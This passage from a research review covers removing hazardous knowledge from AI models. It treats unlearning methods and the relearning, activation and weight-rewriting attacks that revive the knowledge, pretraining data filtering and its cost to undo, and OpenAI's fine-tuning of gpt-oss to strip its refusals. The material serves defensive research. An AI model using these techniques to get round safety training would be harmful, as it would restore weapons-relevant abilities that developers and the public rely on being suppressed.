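| Fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancelling one pattern per layer in the internal signals | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding a fixed string of text to every question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

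Only the fine-tuning attack trained the model, and its ten texts were too few and too general to teach it the answers. After 1,000 such texts, all three models had fully recovered. The deletion attack is even stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there, because removing weights cannot add knowledge. For RMU, the attack removed 0.9% of the weights.

The last row of the table also shows why Li and colleagues' automated search failed. RMU's noise disrupts that kind of search, and Łucki and colleagues succeeded with their own once they adapted it to RMU. The earlier result therefore reflected a weakness in the attack as well as the strength of the defense.

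RMU was therefore no more robust than refusal training, and by most of these measures it was less robust. NPO did better, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO reduced the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU reduced it only to 57.1%.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave their attacker only text loosely related to the missing facts. In one experiment, they made a model forget the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" before fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" afterwards. In another experiment, fine-tuning on public articles about general biology restored answers to WMDP questions, although the articles did not contain those answers.

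The attack recovered missing names and titles more than 70% of the time when unlearning was shallow, and less often when it was deeper. More fine-tuning did not always help the attacker. Hu and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune models without seeing the weights, so keeping the weights private does not by itself rule out this kind of attack.

With language models, it is hard to prove that a fact was absent from all the text used in an attack. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, avoided this problem by using image classifiers. They made the classifiers forget particular pictures, which reduced accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the remaining pictures then raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100%.

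A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures, then given the same fine-tuning, stayed at 50% accuracy on them. The remaining pictures therefore did not contain enough information to classify the forgotten ones, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept that information in their weights. This is the clearest evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge dormant, although it comes from a much simpler kind of model.

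### Why the knowledge comes back so easily

Recent explanations share the idea that unlearning suppresses the whole forget set through something its contents have in common, so undoing the suppression for one part undoes it for the rest.

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe the shared element as an inhibitor, a mechanism inside the model that blocks a type of answer. They illustrate this with a small classifier that learned two groups of points and then unlearned both. Retraining it on one group restored its accuracy on the other to 93%.

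Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that a text's sentence structure matters more than its subject in reviving erased knowledge. Earlier work had found that text on a related topic revived more knowledge than unrelated text, but the related sets were larger, so the models had trained more on them. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of training steps and recorded the highest recovery at any point, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text revived about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

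Another experiment made models forget the names of invented authors. One attack to recover the names used other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. A second used questions about different authors, worded like the forgotten ones ("What is the full name of the author born in…?"). After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first attack recovered nothing, while the second soon brought the names back.

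Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause in the model's representations. These vary from token to token, but most of the variation lies along a few directions, which the researchers call dominant components. Unlearning mainly changes the model along those directions, and relearning reverses the changes there first. If σ² is the amount of variation along a direction, the share of the change that an attacker reverses in *t* steps is approximately

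1 − exp(−*c*σ²*t*),

where *c* is a constant. Suppose *ct* is 3. Along a direction with σ² = 1, the attacker has undone 95% of the unlearning, but along one with σ² = 0.01, only 3%. The formula relies on a simplified, linear model of training. Still, it fits their measurements, in which the attack often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions and much less elsewhere.

### Defenses, and how they fared in other hands

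Each explanation suggests a defense. Qian and colleagues unlearn the material in stages so that the model needs several inhibitors instead of one. In their small classifier, retraining on the second group restored the first to only 30% instead of 93%. Language models also became more resistant, but the team found a stronger attack. Retraining on ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions raised recovered accuracy by an average of 5 points for plain RMU and by up to 10 for the staged version.

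Yoon and colleagues rewrote the forget set in many different sentence structures before unlearning, which made relearning harder and did less damage to the rest of the model. But their main experiments used facts the model had learned by fine-tuning, the kind Deeb and Roger found easier to remove.

Xiao and colleagues direct unlearning away from the dominant components, a method they call MCU. They combined it with an earlier one from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), which strips the dominant directions out of each update to the weights. They started from a basic method called MLP Breaking, which trains some of the model's layers to give outputs unrelated to their original ones. On WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.0%, Deeb and Roger's test gave these results:

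| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With both | 22.8% | 26.4% |

After unlearning with the basic method, retraining recovered about 87% of the original knowledge, corrected for guessing. With both additions, CIR and MCU, it recovered about 4%. The model's MMLU score fell by less than one point. These are by far the most encouraging figures for unlearning. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which another team had developed, and MCU helped little without CIR.

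The results were weaker in computer security. The original model scored 57.6%, and retraining brought the model treated with CIR back to 37.2%, or 31.6% with MCU added. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether clever prompts could revive the knowledge. They did try an attack tailored to their method, but Qian and colleagues' experience is a reason to wait for attacks by people with no stake in the defense.

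Other defenses have already been tested this way. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains the model so that the removed knowledge stays removed even after the worst small change to the model's weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which NPO with SAM was as robust as TAR, which simulates attacks during training and requires much more compute. Xiao and colleagues found SAM's benefits inconsistent.

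Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested many of these methods against the same relearning attack on a version of Llama 3.1. At one training speed, RMU's biology score returned to 63% after about 30 steps. NPO took 40 steps, NPO with SAM took 43 and TAR took 66, and all three ended above 61%. When the researchers trained ten times more slowly, TAR was still at 31% after 510 steps, so a developer who tested only at that speed would have thought it secure.

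Unlike Deeb and Roger, Rosati and colleagues measure how much work it takes to make a model dangerous again, whether or not the information was still in the weights. They also prove a limit on defenses that work by slowing training. Their own defense rescales some of a model's weights and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same but fine-tuning can take only tiny steps. An attacker who understands this defense can restore normal training speed by making the model somewhat larger. The same is true of a broad class of such defenses. The proof does not cover defenses that remove information.

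The remaining defenses are hard to compare because their developers tested them against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of evaluation and offers a common set of nine attacks, which it tests on 21 open-weight models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.

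Unlearning is easier to maintain when a company keeps its model's weights private. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood fine-tuning. But its method produces a fixed change to the weights that can be added again after each round of fine-tuning, and doing so lowered the biology score even of models that had just trained on the forget set. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could therefore reapply the change before giving them access to the result, but someone who has downloaded the weights would have no reason to do so.

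### How much of the recovery is real

Nearly all these results depend on multiple-choice scores, which can rise even if the model has not regained the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports that three models answered 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions correctly without seeing the questions, from clues in the answer options. Fine-tuning might restore a model's ability to notice such clues. The CIR team found signs of this in computer security, where the correct option was the longest in 52% of the 21 questions on which an attack had raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the seven on which it had not.

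The test also poorly matches the material researchers use for unlearning. *SHRED* (2026) searched the official forget set for any long keyword from each correct answer. It found one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method that removed exactly what was in the forget set could therefore leave many WMDP answers intact, and so might look like a failure.

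An experimenter on an AI safety forum took versions of Llama 3 that other teams had unlearned and read what they wrote after an attack, instead of only counting their choices. For a model treated with RMU, an attack on its internal signals raised the biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%, more than halfway back to the original 73.2%. But in a sample of questions where the answer had changed, the model's written reasoning supported the correct answer only 40% of the time, compared with 47% for a variant of RMU. In the other cases, the explanation contradicted the chosen option or had nothing to do with it. Łucki and colleagues had similarly found that adding a string of text allowed models to hold a conversation again, but that they often gave wrong answers with great confidence.

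The unlearning, not the attack, caused part of this confusion. On questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, their reasoning was sound only 60% to 63% of the time. The samples were also small. Even so, a model that picks the right option but cannot explain it would be little help to someone carrying out a long procedure, so these models' scores probably overstate how much dangerous ability returned.

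The same experimenter fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. The RMU model's biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. A model unlearned by gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1% in biology, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had damaged that model so badly that it was guessing at everything, and fine-tuning repaired its general abilities.

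These problems do not account for the main finding. In the Years dataset, the answers are all dates, so none stands out by its length or detail, and knowing about one event helps little with questions about another. On this dataset, the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' RMU model recovered from 33.0% to 64.3%, compared with 68.4% for the original model. After correcting for guessing, that is about 90% of the original model's knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues' pictures also had no multiple-choice wording to exploit.

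## Experiments that keep knowledge out during training

Unlearning usually fails because the knowledge is still in the weights, so some researchers try to keep it out from the start. They intervene during pretraining, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies as the stage when models acquire most of their core knowledge. Anyone who wants to misuse the finished model then has to teach it the subject instead of reviving knowledge it already has. In a post about *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI explains that a model without bomb-making knowledge is unlikely to help anyone make a bomb, even if it never refuses to answer.

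These experiments have gone much better than those on unlearning. Their main weakness is that teaching a model a missing subject can take very little effort.

### Filtering out biological threats

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about biological threats. Their filter has two stages:

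1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. Documents with few or none of these terms go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and decides which to leave out. The examples it learned from included documents that experts had labeled.

Most documents never reach the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training did.

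The strictest version used the blocklist alone and removed every document it caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the last part of training, which used higher-quality text, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier made the filter more careful and reduced this to 4.96%.

Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on WMDP's biology questions, and no better than chance when the researchers scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. This format is harder to game than the original test, on which always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%.

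The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about dangerous biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the strongest of those earlier methods but did not raise the filtered models' scores. The Wikipedia result is the clearer sign that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because unrelated text can only restore knowledge a model still has.

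The team also added false information about dangerous biology to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them use clues in the questions.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried filtering for a wider range of weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained new models on the rest. On a test of harmful capabilities, this eliminated about a third of the advantage over random guessing, so filtering does not always leave a model close to guessing. The filtering caused no loss of useful abilities.

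Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a scientific fact is precise and comes from few documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot state it. Being rude or going along with a harmful request, they say, requires no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering offers little protection against an AI that pursues its own aims.

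### Harmful text in the prompt

Filtering keeps a model from memorizing the removed material, but the model can still use that material if it appears in the prompt. To measure how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question twice, once on its own and once with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

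Models treated with circuit breaking failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. This method, which disrupts a model's internal signals much as RMU does, was one of those that training on Wikipedia articles had undone. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses, since filtering holds up against fine-tuning and circuit breaking interferes with the model's use of information in the prompt. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

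O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so a model that repeats its contents adds little. This argument is good when a model answers a single question about a single abstract, but weaker when an agent can search for hundreds of papers, work out which ones matter and turn them into a plan. An AGI could presumably do this too, so a filter would hold it back only until it had access to the literature.

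A company that runs its own model could use this weakness. It could train one filtered model for everybody and give vetted researchers a version connected to a library of the missing material. That would be simpler than maintaining two models, but the company would have to guard the library.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents must either keep a dangerous sentence or discard the harmless pages around it. A model can learn from the stray sentences that are kept. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, and it still learned some basic French from short quotations.

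Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. Medicine stood in for weapons, because models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for a test to show any difference. A classifier identified medical tokens using the words on both sides, since "virus" means different things in medical and computer security articles. In the stricter of two versions, they replaced each marked token with a blank that the model was never trained to predict.

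To gauge how little medicine a filtered model knew, Rathi and Radford measured its error on medical text and calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match it. For the largest models, token filtering reduced this to less than 1/7,000 of the full training run, while filtering whole documents reduced it only to about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The largest token-filtered models lost a little ability in biology, but the researchers detected no loss in other subjects.

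The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model knew before fine-tuning, not how hard it was to teach. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered one, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. Both filtered models were harder to teach than the RMU model, but by much less than a factor of 7,000.

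The experiment is also relevant to Barez and colleagues' concern that a model may need dangerous knowledge to recognize and refuse dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The strictest token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in other refusals. Apparently, it only had to detect that the subject was unfamiliar. But filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could probably teach such a model to refuse a whole field but not to refuse selectively within it. The document-filtered model did badly even at the broader task, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

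Even a small increase in labeling errors made the filter much less effective. Developers can compensate by removing any training data that looks remotely suspicious. In these experiments, this reduced the models' medical knowledge further, but they also lost some general ability.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size might reverse. A sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few that somebody puts in the prompt. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because a model without the knowledge would have to reason through the subject at length, which gives a monitor more to read. That is plausible for a model on a company's own servers, but someone who downloads a model can run it without a monitor.

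### Collecting knowledge where it can be deleted

Localisation is meant to cope with bad labels. The developer lets the model learn the dangerous subject but steers that learning into a small set of weights, then deletes them. The method that Shilov and colleagues used on Wikipedia, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves some weights for the unwanted subject and handles each piece of text according to its label:

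- On text labeled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but training adjusts only the reserved weights.
- On text labeled as something else, the reserved weights are off, so the others learn to work without them.
- On text with no label, training adjusts everything as usual.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

This method improves on filtering in how it handles unlabeled text. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize in biology, an unlabeled biology article tends to change them more than it changes the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues measured this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were left unlabeled. After the deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1%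 of that amount. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The share that leaked into the rest of the model also fell as models grew, although the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

On Wikipedia, where the model had 254 million weights, the team compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model until its knowledge of biology returned to normal:

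| Method | Biology text needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

Biology made up about 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or roughly 137 million tokens. Recovery after SGTM or strict filtering therefore took about two-thirds as much biology text as the whole encyclopedia contains, which looks like learning the subject nearly from scratch. The RMU model needed less than a tenth of the original biology text.

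SGTM was no harder to undo than the strict filter, but the model kept more of what it had learned from the medicine and chemistry articles, which the strict filter discards. Training took about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. Some of the resistance to relearning may also come from the model being slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability, and the later part of its recovery looked like that of the weakly filtered model.

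Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. For example, text about virology always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the shared part of the network. Deleting the module later removes most of what the model learned about virology. They built an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

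Switching the four modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model from a single training run. A developer could choose a version to suit each user and delete the sensitive modules before releasing the weights. Filtering would need a separate run for each version. In the main comparison, which covered five versions, GRAM performed about as well as filtering while using a fifth of the training compute.

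GRAM's clearest advantage again came when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues score a model on a subject by the fraction of the ordinary model's training that would produce the same performance, so a lower score means better removal. When only half the data was labeled, models scored 0.85 on the unwanted subjects with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. Neither score is close to zero, partly because a model that has learned English can predict much of a virology paper without knowing virology.

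Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As size increased, both methods left the model further behind on the removed subjects and did little harm to the others. The trend is encouraging, but they trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion weights and above. Their test of recovery was also mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, some 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They used the same amount for every size, so the larger models relearned from far less data relative to their original training, which would make them look more resistant. They accept that an attacker with much more data or computing power should expect to recover some of the removed knowledge.

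Researchers have also begun to apply localization to behavior. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments on models with up to 32 billion weights.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

An October 2026 study estimated the dollar cost of undoing a data filter, which is more useful to a policymaker than the number of training steps. It concerns protein language models, which treat a protein as text, with amino acids as the letters. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, but the same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus. For this reason, developers of some released biology models already leave viral data out of training.

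In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. They scored how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model to the largest, agreement on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Filtering hurt the larger models more on viral proteins because they would have learned more from the missing data. Rathi and Radford had seen the same trend in medical text, so it does not seem limited to one kind of data.

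Filtering affected some virus families much more than others. Across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins, it lowered the largest model's agreement by an average of 0.124, but the drop was 0.342 for the family that includes HIV and 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer mainly worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing on this test.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. Even in the most expensive case, full recovery took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, which comes to $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Recovering the ability to rank mutations cost about a third as much.

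Recovery took more computing for larger models. The model with 3 billion weights, about 4.6 times as many as the one with 650 million, needed 3 to 6 times as much. This comparison rests on one training run per model, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in larger models. If the cost grew in proportion to size, restoring a model a thousand times larger than the biggest one here would cost roughly $47,000 to $79,000, which would put off most amateurs but not a well-funded group.

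Maiwald and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two H200 chips for four fine-tuning attacks, or 8.5 chip-hours per attack. Even at 10 chip-hours and $5 per chip-hour, one attack costs $50. Maiwald and colleagues therefore estimated that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

This is consistent with the claim that filtering gives strong resistance, because that claim compares filtering with earlier safeguards. Those gave way after a few dozen or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so a defense that lasts more than ten times as long can still be undone with relatively little fine-tuning. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the amount used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe the amount of fine-tuning as "not a very large amount" and note that anyone equipped to run 100 steps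 could run thousands more with few extra resources.

They put more hope in the scarcity of data. WMDP was expensive to put together, and material on actual weapons might be even harder to collect. The estimate of less than $100 assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a language model. The first assumption is reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. For weapons, how easy the text is to get depends on the subject. The attack on Deep Ignorance used scientific documents. A biologist could probably assemble a similar collection, but a novice would not know which papers to choose. Unpublished know-how would be much harder to find, and an attacker who had it would need the model less.

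Filtering is therefore most useful against people who lack both the expertise to choose the data and the technical skill to use it. It would be more useful if governments also restricted access to the most dangerous datasets. The protein experiments give some support for this, because models did not perform well on a virus family without data from that family.

### When missing knowledge is quick to learn

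Filtering and localisation both assume that a model lacking some knowledge will be slow to acquire it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this is not always true. Their result applies to removal in Deeb and Roger's strict sense, where nobody could learn anything about the missing answer by studying the weights.

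A very small model is enough to prove it. Suppose the task is to repeat a number *x*, which is either 1 or −1. The model multiplies *x* by a single weight *a*, and its developer releases it with *a* = 0. Its output is then always 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error is

½(*a* − 1)².

At *a* = 0 the slope of this curve is −1, so one training step with a learning rate of 1 moves *a* to 1, where the model is perfect. One step is enough, even though the model starts with no knowledge, because the input already contains all the information needed.

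A large language model may be in a similar position with a subject it has not been trained on. It has already learned to read, to reason and to use neighboring subjects, which makes the new subject much easier to learn. Rosati and colleagues also saw general training speed up learning in an experiment with a small language model that had to tell world news from business news. A version with no training on the task learned it in about 75 steps. Another version, which had learned the task and then undergone unlearning, took about 252. A version that started from random weights, with no general training, had not learned it after 1,000.

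The proof shows only that missing information is no guarantee by itself; filtering could still work. A guarantee would also have to limit how fast the model can learn, which depends on something unrelated to knowledge.

Different sets of weights can give a model identical outputs for every input but make it respond differently to training. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 4 and stores the 4 as the product of two weights, which could be 2 and 2, or 8 and ½. A small change to the ½ has a large effect because the model multiplies it by 8. At the same learning rate, a training step moves the product about eight times as far as it would with 2 and 2. An attacker who has the weights can look for an equivalent version that learns quickly.

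Rosati and colleagues applied this idea to two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered one and the one with the strictest filter. They rewrote the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly, without changing how either behaved at the start. They then fine-tuned every version on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested it on 100 questions that they had held back:

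| Model | Score on training questions | Score on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, rewriting removed all of the filtered model's resistance. It also made the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the dangerous material, look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance results in Deep Ignorance are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the choice of numbers used to write the model down.

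That is more than the experiment can support. The held-back questions are the better measure, since a model can memorize the ones it trains on. On the held-back questions, rewriting reduced the filtered model's deficit from about 15 points to 6. With only 100 questions and three runs per version, the remaining gap could be chance or a real effect of the filter. None of the four versions was an unfiltered model rewritten to learn quickly, which might again have scored higher than the filtered one.

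The attack was also narrow. It used a single budget of 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, and trained on multiple-choice questions instead of scientific papers. The filtered model scored 45.3% on the held-back questions, about the same as always choosing the longest option would, so part of the improvement may reflect test-taking skill. Rosati and colleagues also used the plainest training algorithm, in which the choice of numbers has a direct and predictable effect, and more elaborate algorithms would need a separate analysis. They limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, and accept that filtering can still slow an attack.

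Even so, the experiment is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a filtered model as safe to release. The number of training steps needed for recovery is measured on one set of weights, but an attacker can choose a different set that gives the same outputs. Rosati's earlier work on defenses that rescale weights ran into the same weakness. A fair test would have to search for the version of the model that learns fastest.

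*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the newest attempt to improve on filtering, filters medical text out of the training data and also suppresses medical knowledge during training by alternating normal steps with gradient ascent. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way had to be fine-tuned on more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to Deep Ignorance, a $50 attack would cost about $1,000. But suppression can remove little knowledge of a subject that was never in the training data, so much of the extra delay probably comes from weights that respond slowly to training. An attacker who rewrote those weights might be able to undo some of the delay.

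## Capability removal in released models

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, to which 75 experts contributed, came out in May 2024, when early tests of unlearning still looked promising. It gave less than a page to removing hazardous capabilities and cautioned that every technical method for reducing AI's risks has limitations. Developers have since released several models after filtering dangerous material out of their training data. Outsiders can test how such a model behaves, but they can rarely find out how it would have behaved without the filtering.

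### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

Maiwald and colleagues describe data filtering as widely used in commercial language models, citing reports on models including Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, but do not say what each company removed. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, observe that recent safety reports on open-weight models have tended to measure how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Refusal rates give little indication of what the model can do once someone has trained the refusals away.

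OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful text out of the training data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half.

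These descriptions omit how much text the filters removed and how often they missed something dangerous. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, reports the share of documents each of its filters caught. Experimental filters have varied so much in strength that, without such details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how strong the gpt-oss filter is.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before the release, Wallace and colleagues attacked the larger model, which has 117 billion weights, as a skilled and well-funded adversary might. They first trained it to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking.

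OpenAI judged both versions against a threshold it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the threshold in its field.

The biology version improved on many tests, partly because it now answered questions that the original had refused. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the threshold. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, on which the two models did about equally well on average. The biology version was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. One test used procedures that scientists had written from their own laboratory work and that were not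 available online. The top fifth of experts scored at least 36.4%, and no model scored that high.

Extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so training could not help by removing refusals, and its failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or misusing its tools. No model could take over any of OpenAI's five practice networks unaided. Sixteen months later, AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra showed that this result was already out of date.

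OpenAI considered these tests when it decided to release the model, but they reveal little about whether filtering made it safer. The most direct test would have been to train the model on the documents the filter removed and see how much its abilities improved. Wallace and colleagues did not try this, and acknowledge it might have produced further gains. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI has not published the documents.

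An attacker like the one Wallace and colleagues imagined could have afforded some of this training. They assumed a computing budget of at least $1 million and less than $10 million. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $8.4 million at $4 an hour. Wallace and colleagues assumed that their attacker could not build such a model from scratch, but teaching an existing model one missing subject would take far less computing.

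The browser also makes the results hard to interpret, because a model can use it to look up subjects that its training left out. The scores therefore reflect both what the model had learned and what it could find online. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing requests. Still, the browser makes the test more realistic, since an attacker would have one too.

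Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of about the same general capability. OpenAI had halved the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well in biology once both had stopped refusing. So halving the data seems to have had little effect, perhaps because the remaining half taught much the same facts. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. That may be true of ordinary biology texts, but the comparison does not test the weapons filters, because Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data had gone through similar ones.

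OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it added a test of the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures. The reviewers worked from an early draft, some unpublished details and a one-hour discussion, and did not repeat the attack themselves.

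OpenAI also considered the release acceptable because, on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already came close to the attacked version of gpt-oss. Two of these models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI had not attacked the competing models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what they could do. If so, gpt-oss added even less to the danger than the test scores indicate. Filtering by any one company is limited for the same reason, because an attacker can use another company's model instead. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually make dangerous abilities freely available.

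### Leaving viruses out of biology models

Developers of some specialized biology models have excluded a more clearly defined body of data from training. Evo 2, which predicts and generates DNA, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria.

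Brian Hie, one of the developers of the Evo models, told The New York Times (2026), "We just wanted to be extra careful." Moritz Hanke, a biosecurity researcher, praised the decision and noted that developers get no guidance on what to leave out. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Evo models as among only a handful of biological design tools with any such safeguard.

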